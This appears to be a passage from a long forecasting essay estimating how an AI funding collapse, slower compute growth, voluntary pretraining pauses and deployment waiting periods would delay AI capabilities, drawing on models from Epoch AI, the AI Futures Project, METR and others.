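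Failed neoclouds would free some chips. In October, Musk predicted "guppy-level death and consolidation" among the more than 200 neoclouds, though he has an interest in the outcome because SpaceX also rents out compute. Older neocloud projects may survive. *The Perilous State of the AI Trade* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) reports that about 96% of CoreWeave's debt costs around 7% interest because its customers have good credit. CoreWeave could therefore keep its existing data centers running even if it couldn't afford new ones.

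A lab can take over a working data center quickly. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, which SpaceX's AI business had built for itself. Colossus 1 has the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, a quarter of what Anthropic had at the end of 2025. Acquiring a data center through bankruptcy would take longer, and its chips would lose value in the meantime. Much of the fiber laid before 2001 could sit unused for years until someone needed it, but a chip that sits idle for a year loses about a quarter of its value relative to new chips if those improve by 35% over that year.

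Compute would get cheap only if demand fell. In 2026 the price of renting chips rose by about 30%, and demand for AI output was growing about tenfold a year while supply grew three- to fourfold, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). If lenders left while customers kept buying, compute would stay expensive, but the labs would have more revenue to pay for it. If customers left too, compute would be cheap, but most labs would have little money to buy it. Alphabet would gain most then because it would still have advertising income.

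### Customers or research?

A lab short of compute can free chips for research by serving fewer customers. Labs already make such choices. OpenAI shut down its video model Sora partly to free compute, and Anthropic limits use during busy weekday hours, according to Tech Brew's *The great compute crunch* (2026).

OpenAI's compute was split about evenly between research and serving customers in 2025. If it moved half of the customers' share to research, its research compute would rise by 50%. But OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, and its annualized revenue is also $50 billion. If half of the compute still goes to customers, each dollar spent on serving them brings in about two dollars. If OpenAI moved that compute to research, it would lose enough revenue to rent twice as much. It would do better to start with the compute used by free users, who bring in less revenue.

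Anthropic would gain even less. It spent $2.4 billion on compute to serve customers in the first half of 2026 and brought in $16.3 billion, nearly seven dollars for each dollar spent. Kahn puts its research compute at $9.7 billion over the same months. That is hard to reconcile with Forlini's figure of $5.6 billion for all compute in the second quarter, so the $9.7 billion may be the total for both uses. Either way, research took at least three quarters of the compute. Moving half of the compute that serves customers to research would increase research compute by only about 13% to 17%.

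The same numbers also support the opposite worry, that investors short of money would push labs to do less research. If paying customers are waiting, a lab that moves a chip from research to serving them earns several times what the chip costs. Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) predicted that struggling AI companies would shrink, raise prices and look for defense contracts.

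Anthropic's shareholders couldn't simply order such a change. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says that its founders hold 50.1% of the votes on general matters and that a trust whose members have no financial stake elects most of the board. Investors could still refuse to buy more shares, but in a funding collapse they would already be doing that. The lab's need for money would probably put more pressure on it than its shareholders could.

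Labs also have a commercial reason to keep doing research. OpenAI's revenue stalled after customers were disappointed by GPT-6.2, so a lab that stops improving its models can lose sales within months. I expect labs would drop speculative projects first and keep the research that improves products such as coding agents, which also makes models more capable. If Anthropic moved a third of its research compute to serving customers, one year of compute growth at the reduced rate of about 1.5-fold would make up the loss.

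### Richer companies and governments

The hyperscalers could rescue a failing lab. They held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are already Anthropic's suppliers, investors, customers and competitors. Buying Anthropic would be very hard because investors recently valued it at more than $1 trillion, and its founders and trust could resist a sale. A supplier could more easily accept new shares instead of rent for computing power.

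A merger would save the researchers and their models, but the buyer might put its own projects first. The merged lab could also be stronger than the current leader. For example, Google DeepMind and Anthropic together had the equivalent of 2.8 million H100s at the end of 2025, 59% more than OpenAI, the largest single lab. The most capable model could therefore keep improving quickly even if total compute grew slowly.

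The US government might fund frontier development for security reasons. In August 2025, it took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel for about $9 billion. AI builders need about $500 billion a year in outside money, roughly half the US defense budget. Paying for one lab's compute at Anthropic's recent rate would cost about $40 billion a year, or 4% of that budget. The government could afford to keep one or two labs going but could hardly sustain the whole build-out. Voters who have just rejected data centers might object to even that, and officials would probably want control over the models in return.

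### China after an American bust

Chinese developers draw on state investment, subsidies and private capital, and Chatham House argues that an American bust would therefore hurt them less. Chatham House also wrongly assumed that models had nearly stopped improving, but its argument about funding doesn't depend on that.

China is mainly short of chips. Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has only about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the world's largest, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. An American bust would not help Huawei make more chips, but it might leave Nvidia with unsold chips and a strong reason to lobby for exports to China. Chatham House thinks Washington might tighten export controls instead.

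The best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, were about four months behind the leading closed models in the first half of 2026. If American labs slowed down, Chinese developers could catch up within months. They would then have to advance the frontier themselves with much less compute, so they would probably not restore the old pace.

### Which companies would continue

Alphabet is the safest of the five. It already pays for most of its own expansion and owns about a quarter of the world's AI compute. The other four vary widely in how safe they are.

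| Company | What it could live on | Main weakness | Probable result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alphabet | Advertising and cloud income | Managers may decide they have built enough | Continues with modest cuts |
| Meta | Advertising income and large savings | Spends more than it earns | Continues, but builds less |
| Anthropic | About $211 billion and fast-growing revenue | Rents nearly everything | Continues for at least two years |
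| SpaceX | Its own data centers and $75 billion from its June listing | Relies heavily on Anthropic's rent | Continues on a smaller scale, or mainly rents out chips |
| OpenAI | $50 billion of annualized revenue | Revenue only matches its 2026 compute budget | Needs a partner or deep cuts |

OpenAI has about $750 billion in compute commitments (Parekh, 2026) and, unlike Anthropic and SpaceX, has not sold shares to the public. Its cash reserves could delay a crisis, but it would probably be the first of the five companies to need help after a funding collapse. Most neoclouds would stop expanding, and stronger companies would take over many of their data centers.

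If builders cut spending by between 22% and 50% and held it there, total compute would grow about three- to fourfold in three years, compared with sevenfold under their own plans. Frontier labs that raised their share of that compute by half would have four to six times as much as before. Three or four companies could still afford to train frontier models at that scale, and Alphabet would be the most likely to lead.

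## How much later would capabilities arrive if compute grew more slowly?

Three years after losing their outside funding, AI builders would have a little over half the compute they had planned. How much this would delay the next capabilities depends on how closely capability follows compute. In the simplest account, by Whitfill and colleagues, time horizon (the length of task an AI can complete) grows in proportion to compute, so halving compute growth also halves progress.

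### From compute to time horizon

The first part of the model multiplies training compute, *C*, by algorithmic efficiency, *A*, to get "effective" compute, because better algorithms get more out of each operation. Time horizon depends only on this product, so doubling compute has the same effect as doubling algorithmic efficiency.

The second part concerns research. Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which use experimental compute, *E*. In the model, the growth rate of *A* is proportional to *E*^λ / *A*^β. More experiments speed progress up, but each improvement makes the next one harder to find. The result follows in four steps:

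1. Algorithms can improve at a steady rate only if *E*^λ and *A*^β grow equally fast. The growth rate of *A* must therefore settle at λ/β times the growth rate of *E*. If experimental compute stopped growing, algorithmic progress would gradually fade.
2. Time horizon grows at γ times the combined growth rates of *C* and *A*, where γ is the percentage gain in time horizon from 1% more effective compute.
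3. If training and experiments keep the same shares of a lab's research compute, *C* and *E* both grow at the same rate, *g*. Time horizon then grows at γ × (1 + λ/β) × *g*.
4. Time horizon and OpenAI's research compute both grew at roughly constant rates up to 2025. This is possible only if γ is constant too. If γ stays constant, any future change in *g* changes progress by the same percentage.

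These growth rates are logarithmic. Compute that triples every year has a growth rate of ln 3, or 1.10. At half that rate, compute increases 1.7-fold per year.

Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at 0.454, so ten times the training compute gives a time horizon 2.8 times as long. They take a value of 0.95 for λ/β from earlier work on OpenAI. Together, these values imply that time horizon grows 0.89 times as fast as compute. This fits OpenAI's record, in which the two trends have nearly the same slope.

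### The test on Llama and Qwen

Whitfill and colleagues checked whether γ is constant by comparing models that use the same algorithms but different amounts of training compute. They used Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, which each come in several sizes. If the theory holds, plotting time horizon against training compute on logarithmic scales should give a straight line for each family, with the same slope.

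The analysis used 30 data points, covering about a 10,000-fold range of compute. Most of the time horizons were inferred from benchmark scores. Llama was also tested on the task suite of METR, the research group that developed the time-horizon measure, though less carefully than METR usually does it. A single slope explained about 91% of the variation that remained after allowing for differences between model families and benchmarks (R² = 0.906).

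The lines flattened for the largest models, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same text, which left the largest model with too little data for its size. Whitfill and colleagues therefore replaced each model's actual compute with the smallest amount that could have achieved the same training loss (prediction error). This raised R² to 0.949.

The test covers only two families, and a curve that flattens slightly fits even better, with an R² of 0.972. The test also checks only half of the theory. A straight line shows that training compute raises time horizon in a regular way, but it does not show whether experimental compute drives algorithmic progress, as Whitfill and colleagues assume. Their estimate of algorithmic progress, 3.5-fold a year, has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2-fold to 37-fold.

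Equal proportional increases in time horizon are also not equally difficult. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes, but difficulty rose steadily for longer tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 date from 2024, when most models had time horizons under half an hour. If some of these models were in the easier range, γ is too high for longer tasks, and later milestones need more compute than the model predicts.

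### What a slowdown in OpenAI's spending would do

Whitfill and colleagues applied their result to OpenAI's 2025 projection of its compute spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. With the projected compute, AI would complete one-month tasks with 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. It would reach 80% reliability on these tasks seven years later than on the old trend. Later milestones are delayed most because more of the progress toward them happens after compute growth slows.

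If returns to compute diminish, as the flattening curve suggests, delays would be longer. AI would then reach 50% reliability on one-week tasks seven years late instead of two. Whitfill and colleagues describe this scenario as primarily illustrative.

The four-year delay for one-month tasks depends heavily on the 2029 starting point, which assumes that time horizon doubles every seven months. Ryan Greenblatt (2025) estimated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that the doubling time was about 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024 and around 210 historically. At 135 days, the progress expected by mid-2029 would arrive in early 2028, before slower spending had much effect, and most of the four-year delay would disappear.

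### Turning slower growth into a delay

Let *r* be the new growth rate of compute divided by the old one. If compute had been growing 3-fold a year and slows to 1.5-fold, *r* = ln 1.5 / ln 3 = 0.37. Progress then runs at 37% of its former speed, and a doubling that used to take seven months takes 19.

If the slowdown lasts *s* years and the old growth rate then returns, later milestones come *s* × (1 − *r*) years late. Two slow years produce only about nine months of normal progress, so they delay later milestones by 1.3 years. If growth never recovers, a milestone that was *T* years away when compute slowed comes *T* × (1/*r* − 1) years late, by the earlier formula.

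The next table repeats the example with the faster doubling time that Greenblatt found. METR has published newer measurements, but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warns that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

| | 7-month doubling | 135-day doubling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Doubling time while compute grows 1.5-fold a year | 19 months | 12 months |
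| Delay from two slow years | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |
| Time horizon after those two years | 4.5 times shorter than on trend | 11 times shorter than on trend |
| Delay to a milestone five doublings away, if growth never recovers | 5 years | 3.2 years |

Two years of slower compute growth lead to a 1.3-year delay in both columns because the delay is how much later a given level of effective compute arrives. The doubling time determines only how much capability the labs would have gained in those 1.3 years.

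The delay is therefore less sensitive to measurement problems than a forecast date is. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of METR's analysis, but that one kind of systematic error could shift the time horizons by a factor of 2.3. That shift, about 1.2 doublings, would move a forecast date by eight months at the old pace but leave the 1.3-year delay unchanged.

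The faster doubling causes a different problem for the theory, which assumes that time horizon and compute both grow at constant rates. If compute growth did not speed up in 2025, something else caused the extra progress. If the old 210-day doubling pace came from compute, and the extra progress continued even when compute growth slowed, progress would fall to 59% of its speed before the slowdown instead of 37%. Two years of slower compute growth would then delay capabilities by about 0.8 years.

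The same reasoning gives delays for the spending cuts in the previous section. After three years without outside money, builders would be about a year behind their planned compute. Freezing their spending would put them about nine months behind, and halving it about 18 months. The three years start when deliveries slow, probably in 2028 if the money stopped in January 2027.

These delays would shrink if compute later caught up with its old path. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* concludes that, for this to happen after a government lifts a limit on training compute, progress must be able to return to where it would have been. Catching up is easier after a legal limit, when the chips may already exist, than after a funding collapse, when nobody has built them. In the two-year example, compute grows 2.25-fold instead of 9-fold, so it would have to grow sixfold a year to catch up over the next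 two years.

### Adding human researchers

So far, experimental compute has been the model's only input to algorithmic research. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add researchers' labor, giving it about two thirds of the weight and experimental compute the rest. If staff kept growing about 1.6-fold a year, as OpenAI's has, halving compute growth would cut progress by about 45% instead of 50%.

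The difference is small because slower compute growth still affects training directly. In the example with 1.5-fold compute growth, the same formula gives 48% of normal speed, so two slow years delay capabilities by about one year. Whitfill and colleagues also note that staff growth would probably fall along with compute growth, since the same investors pay for both. If the two fell equally, the original result would hold.

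At the other extreme, algorithms might keep improving 3.5-fold a year no matter how little compute researchers had. A shortage of compute would still delay AI by making training runs smaller. Progress would run at 71% of its former speed, so two years at that pace would delay capabilities by seven months.

### When AI does the research

Unlike human labor, AI labor can grow without hiring. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, who may then improve the algorithms again. This could lead to software-only acceleration. Whitfill and colleagues' result applies only until that acceleration begins.

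Their appendix provides enough numbers for a rough estimate of when it would begin. Suppose AI does all the research labor and the number of chips stays fixed:

1. The algorithms become twice as efficient, so the lab can run twice as many AI researchers.
2. Labor has a weight of 0.67, so research effort rises by 2^0.67, or 1.6-fold. It doesn't double because the extra researchers have to share the same compute for experiments.
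3. The next doubling is harder to achieve. To keep up the same pace, effort has to rise by 2^(1/0.95), or 2.1-fold.
4. Effort has risen too little, so each doubling takes longer than the last.

On these numbers, software progress slows once compute stops growing. But if each doubling in efficiency also made every AI researcher 50% more productive, labor would triple and research effort would rise 2.1-fold, just enough to keep progress at the same pace. Any larger productivity gain would make progress accelerate on the same chips. The inputs are too uncertain to tell whether the labs are above or below this threshold.

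If funding collapsed below the line, AI researchers would keep progress going for a while after compute growth stopped, but it would eventually fade. Above the line, a collapse could slow the acceleration but would not stop it. In that case, a slump that began after AI had taken over most research might delay later milestones by only months.

Acceleration also depends on AI researchers choosing useful problems, and a lab can't easily check whether they are doing so. In *AI Takeoff*, Ron Bodkin (2026) modeled a case where AI improves much faster at running experiments than at judging whether the results matter. Slower improvement in judgment delayed AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by 20 months, which is longer than the delay from two years of slow compute growth. Uncertainty about how AI does research may therefore matter more to a forecast than uncertainty about funding.

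### Do experiments need more and more compute?

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. By this formula, a lab with half the compute and the same labor makes software progress 27% more slowly. A note by METR (2026) includes a guess that AI would have to make researchers about 3.5 times as productive to double the overall speed of AI research, and Greenblatt's formula gives almost exactly the same answer.

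AI may already be helping researchers by about that much. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports a March 2026 poll of 130 people on its research teams. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with the company's Mythos Preview model as without AI. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt considered it very unlikely that this gain was equivalent to everyone working four times as fast. People may produce more code without producing four times as much useful research.

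Even a real fourfold gain would not eliminate the delay from having less compute. A lab with half the compute and much better AI help might make faster progress than it does today. But the delay is measured against the progress it would make with the same AI help and all the compute, and it would still be 27% slower than that.

Compute may also have contributed more to past acceleration than it seems. METR attributed about 80% of the recent speed-up in Anthropic's research to AI. Tadepalli argues that when researchers have more ideas to test, their lab has a strong reason to give them more compute, so ideas and compute grow together. After he accounts for the growth in compute, AI's share falls below half. If he is right, a funding collapse could remove much of the acceleration that people now credit to AI.

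Much of the apparent progress in software may also depend on scale. Epoch AI suggests that a few innovations that work better in larger training runs could account for much of the measured gain in efficiency. Labs would gain less from those innovations if their runs stopped growing. But Epoch AI also suggests that most software progress may come from better data, which might not require increasingly large experiments. It warns that some estimates of software progress could change almost tenfold under different assumptions.

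Developers with little compute provide a rough natural experiment. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, and says that less compute makes experiments harder to run. The best Chinese models are only months behind the leading ones, but this is weak evidence that compute matters little, because followers can learn from the leaders' published methods and train on their models' outputs. A frontier lab short of money would have nobody ahead of it to copy.

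### Pauses and waiting periods

In late November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would voluntarily wait at least six more weeks before starting its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training. The company's other research will continue. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), the forecasting group AI Futures Project estimates that this will delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though it thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

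Amodei also proposed that labs wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls this offer inadequate. But in the AI Futures Project's model, a 14-day wait kept up throughout the period when AI takes over AI research would delay capabilities more than the six-week pause in pretraining would.

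In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same model to estimate delays to superintelligence. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimated the effect of a stricter policy, which would cap research on new capabilities at 15% of a company's compute from January 2027.

| Interruption | What the lab loses | Modeled delay |
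| --- | --- | --- |
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | An earlier start for one model | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Slightly better AI help with research | About 2 weeks to fully automated AI research, 37 days to superintelligence |
| 60-day wait for each new model | Better AI help with research | 126 days to superintelligence |
| 60–90-day wait for each new model | Better AI help with research | About 2 months to fully automated AI research, 3.5–5 months to automating nearly all white-collar work |
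| 15% cap on capabilities research | Most of its compute for experiments and training | About a year to very rapid, AI-driven progress |
| Two years of 1.5-fold compute growth | Chips that would have arrived | 1.3 years to later milestones |

The last row uses Whitfill and colleagues' model, which leaves out AI-driven research. All the other estimates come from the AI Futures Project or its model, so they aren't independent of each other.

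A late pretraining run slows progress so little because researchers keep working while they wait. They use the same chips for experiments, and the run can start with better algorithms than it would have had six weeks earlier. The slowdown could be larger if the lab needed the new model for its research.

A 60-day wait before a lab can use its newest model can delay progress by more than 60 days, because the wait also slows research. The lab has to rely on an older model, which produces somewhat weaker successors. Suppose better AI help doubles the speed of research every 180 days. A lab that always uses 60-day-old models would then do research at about 79% of the speed it otherwise could, and would lose about 75 days over a year. The true loss would be larger, because slower research also delays the models that would have helped next.

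But the delay isn't much longer, according to Gould and Bostock, because research continues with the best model that has completed its wait, and that model is only slightly behind the newest one.

The effect also depends on what the wait blocks. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, Anna Wang (2026) considered a rule that would also stop a lab from training its next version during the wait. She decided against it partly because the lab would keep finding better algorithms in the meantime and could make a larger jump in capabilities when training resumed.

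Lifland and Dean (2026) argue in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* that a cap on research compute slows progress immediately, while a waiting period has more of its effect over the longer term. In Larsen and Dean's example, a company uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research, so a 15% cap would cut the compute for that research by more than three quarters.

A funding collapse resembles a cap more than a pause, because it reduces the compute available for both training and experiments. It would take effect much later than a cap, though, and would be milder if labs kept half of their planned compute and divided it between research and customers as before. If a cap that removes over three quarters of research compute delays capabilities by a year, then under the AI Futures Project's way of modeling progress, a funding collapse that halves research compute should delay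 them by less. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, the delay from such a collapse is about a year.

If a lender delays a single data center by six weeks, the delay may have almost no effect on capabilities, since the lab can continue its research on the chips it has. Losing a tenth of new chips every year would slow capabilities more than one dramatic pause.

### Larger projects take longer to build

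Compute growth may slow even if lenders stay confident. In an article on lead times, Epoch AI argues that each tenfold increase in a lab's compute adds about a year between planning a project and using the resulting model. Its estimates show how the main constraint changes as investment grows:

| Investment in compute | Main constraint | Estimated lead time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | Almost none |
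| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | About 6 months |
| $3 billion | Building a data center | 1–2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | Building a very large data center or power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | Upgrading a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | Building a new advanced chip factory | 4–5 years |

Even without a bust, a feedback loop slows the growth in compute, because better models require larger projects, which take longer to build. Investors prefer to see what each stage of expansion earns before paying for the next, so longer projects also make them wait longer for evidence.

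At the time of Epoch AI's analysis, OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute, and that total was growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, it would reach $1 trillion around 2030. In Epoch AI's projection, longer lead times delay this to around 2035, because the delays accumulate as investment grows. Adding just one year for each tenfold increase would delay it by less than two years in total.

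The 2026 spending figures suggest that investors are less willing to wait for evidence than Epoch AI assumed. Lenders financed Anthropic's chips and data centers far ahead of its revenue, and hyperscalers signed leases years before the buildings would open. Investors can shorten the loop by committing money before they know the results of the previous stage. Epoch AI also allowed for other ways to shorten it, such as applying for permits before securing the money, and said lead times might grow by only four months for each tenfold increase.

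As frontier labs use a larger share of the world's AI compute, Epoch AI expects their growth to depend more on total chip production. Chip production would have to speed up for the labs to keep growing at the recent rate. Factories take time to build no matter how much investors spend, so chipmakers would need to start new ones years before anyone needed the chips.

Long lead times would also delay the effect of a funding collapse on AI. If chipmakers responded to a slump in 2027 by postponing a new factory that takes four to five years to build, labs might barely notice at first, but they would have less compute than otherwise starting in 2031 or 2032. Even if funding returned after two years and chipmakers started the factory then, the shortage would last until it opened in 2033 or 2034.

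## How should forecasts of AI timelines account for these loops?

A two-year slump in compute growth would delay later capabilities by about 1.3 years, but the slump may never happen, so a forecast should weight the delay by the slump's probability. It also should not add a slowdown that the forecasting model already includes.

### What the main models assume about money and politics

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, forecasts a series of milestones in AI research. The first is the automated coder, an AI so useful that the leading lab would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. The second is the superhuman AI researcher, which makes the human researchers unnecessary too. As in Whitfill and colleagues' model, capability depends on training compute multiplied by software efficiency. The AI Futures Project's model adds AI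 that gradually takes over the work of improving the software.

The forecasters decide in advance how fast compute will grow. They think growth may soon slow, possibly because of limits on investment, chip production or energy. Assuming slower growth in compute and staff made their forecast about a year later than their previous model's. But nothing that happens in the simulation changes how fast compute grows. If AI ruined a thousand software companies in 2028, the lab would still receive its planned chips in 2029.

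*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes a newer version of the model that forecasts the leading lab's revenue. The model uses revenue to estimate when the automated coder will arrive, but not how much compute the lab can afford. Halstead notes that the compute figures date from December 2025 and that he now expects more capital spending than he did then. The model's compute path may therefore be too low, leaving aside the possibility of a bust.

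The forecasters account for politics only through the conditions they place on their dates. In August they clarified that the dates assume progress goes "as fast as is technically feasible", without government intervention. In November they assumed "no substantial deliberate slowdown". Both conditions exclude the backlash loop. It is less clear whether they also exclude a market crash, which is neither deliberate nor a technical limit.

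Readers who expect a deliberate slowdown need to adjust the forecast. Suppose it gives a 60% chance of reaching a milestone by the end of 2027 if nobody slows AI down. A 10% chance of a slowdown that pushes the milestone past that date would lower the overall chance to 54%.

In Epoch AI's model, *GATE* (2025), investment responds to AI:

1. Investment pays for chips and for research on hardware and software.
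2. The resulting compute determines how many of the economy's tasks AI can do.
3. Automation raises output, and part of the extra output goes back into AI.

An imaginary "social planner" decides how much to invest to maximize a typical household's consumption over time. The main loop is therefore amplifying, although expanding quickly costs extra. In an optional setting, the planner is unsure how much compute automation requires and revises its estimate as results come in. This captures part of the doubt loop, since poor results can reduce investment.

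But the planner can't panic or run out of credit. The model has only one household, so nobody owes money to anyone else. Users can assume that workers replaced by AI never work again, but those workers have no mortgages to default on.

The simplest method is to extend a past trend, but the forecast depends heavily on which trend is used. *METR Time Horizons* puts the recent doubling time at about 3.5 months, half the older figure of seven. Five more doublings would take 35 months at the older rate and 17.5 at the recent one. The difference is slightly longer than the delay from a two-year slump. Spending on compute was growing very fast in both periods, so extending either trend assumes that spending keeps growing or that something else replaces it.

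| Method | How compute grows | Disruption to credit | Doubt to investor withdrawal | Backlash to restriction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Futures Model | Along a path set in advance | Left out | Only as a fixed slowdown | Excluded by assumption |
| GATE | As the planner chooses | Left out | Partly, with the optional setting | Left out |
| Trend extrapolation | As it did in the past | Left out | Left out | Left out |

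Forecasters have been fairly good at predicting spending without modeling these loops. The discussion under *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions* quotes a retrospective on two older models, one by Ajeya Cotra and one by Tom Davidson. Both came close on how much companies would spend and how much computing a dollar would buy. Their large error was in algorithmic progress, which ran at 200% a year instead of the 30% they assumed. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, written for a scenario in which AI takes over AI research, projected that data-center spending would reach about $1 trillion in its final year. Four hyperscalers alone will probably spend that much in 2027. But all these forecasts were tested in a boom, so their success is weak evidence of how they would do in a bust.

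### The METR estimate and the November update

Between August and October 2026, METR spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the team reviewed compute and staffing figures and performance data on released and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

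The estimate is uncertain. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times the old pace. Different ways of analyzing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other labs' models lowers the figure to 1.4. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, which may be easier for AI than most real work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of what the team found most informative, so outsiders can't check that evidence.

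Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, moved their forecasts much earlier. They now all think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, and they give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. They calculated that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even in their most aggressive forecast, the chance of this happening by November was less than 4%. The multiplier fits METR's figures, since 80% of a doubling, measured proportionally, is 2^0.8, or about 1.7.

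They estimated the arrival date in several ways:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher arrives |
| --- | --- |
| Extend employees' reports of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgment | July or September 2027 |
| Keep only the AI Futures Model runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

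The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because all of them draw on METR's estimate or on evidence from Anthropic. If the true speed-up were 1.4, the same calculation would put AI's part of it at only about 1.3, and the last method would presumably give a later date. Adding an estimate of 1.2 for May 2026 as a second condition already makes that method's dates later.

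The METR estimate also affects how much a loss of funding would hurt. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up, though Tadepalli thinks compute for experiments explains much of it. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates how much AI must be helping researchers:

1. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, so doubling the overall pace requires algorithms to improve two to three times as fast.
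2. Researchers also need compute to test ideas. If labor and compute matter equally, labor has to rise by the square of that, or four to nine times.
3. The easiest improvements run out sooner at the faster pace, so the gain today may need to be about tenfold.

Anthropic staff informally reported a gain of about twelvefold. Cotra calculates that ten times as much labor would make algorithms improve only about three times as fast if compute for experiments stayed the same, so losing chips would still slow progress.

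### Short timelines leave the loops little time

If a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, most of the loops will take effect too late to prevent it. Lost investment and refused sites would mainly reduce compute from 2028 onward, and software defaults would probably do little before 2029.

Governments or labs could act faster by restricting research directly, but the November forecast assumes they won't. The forecast for 2027 therefore leaves out the loop that could change it most, and the other loops would hardly affect it.

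These loops are more likely to affect later milestones. In the model described in *How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute*, research progress depends almost entirely on compute for experiments once AI does most of the labor. A compute shortage that began in 2028 might therefore slow the step from a superhuman AI researcher to superintelligence (AI far better than the best people at almost everything), but only if that step was still incomplete when the shortage began.

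### Longer forecasts give them more

Mowshowitz thinks a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is possible but less than 50% likely. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if there were no deliberate slowdown and nothing close to one had appeared by the end of 2028. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that plans should work both if AI takes over research in 2027 and if it takes longer. It also reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030.

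The AI Futures Project's own forecasters disagreed widely as recently as August. The table gives their forecasts for the automated coder, the earlier milestone:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

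Lifland chose later dates mainly because the model might contain mistakes and labs might run short of useful training data. He had also allowed for mistakes in an earlier model, and the later date proved more accurate. METR's estimate is strong evidence that one lab has sped up, but it can't show whether a data shortage will slow that lab in 2028. With typical settings, GATE projected that AI able to do almost everything would arrive in 2034, though it was calibrated before the recent acceleration. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives another reason for later dates, since larger projects take longer to build even when investors remain willing to fund them.

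In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the writer Scott Alexander gives a 50% chance that it will take less than four years to get from AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs to AI smarter than human geniuses in 90% of fields, and a 25% chance that it will take more than ten. The disruption loop would be most likely to slow development in this interval, when AI could replace most office workers but had not yet surpassed the best scientists. However, Alexander expects businesses to take even longer than that to adopt the AI, so layoffs and defaults might still come too late to slow development.

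### How much a possible shock moves a forecast

Suppose there is a 20% chance each year of a funding shock, and the first one delays frontier AI development by 1.3 years. The 20% is only an illustration, because nobody knows the real probability. The chance of at least one shock in *T* years is 1 − 0.8^*T*, and multiplying this by 1.3 years gives the average delay.

| Milestone due in | Chance of a shock before then | Average delay, at most | Average delay if chips keep arriving for a year |
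| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 year | 20% | 0.26 years | None |
| 2 years | 36% | 0.47 years | 0.26 years |
| 3 years | 49% | 0.63 years | 0.47 years |
| 5 years | 67% | 0.87 years | 0.77 years |
| 10 years | 89% | 1.16 years | 1.13 years |

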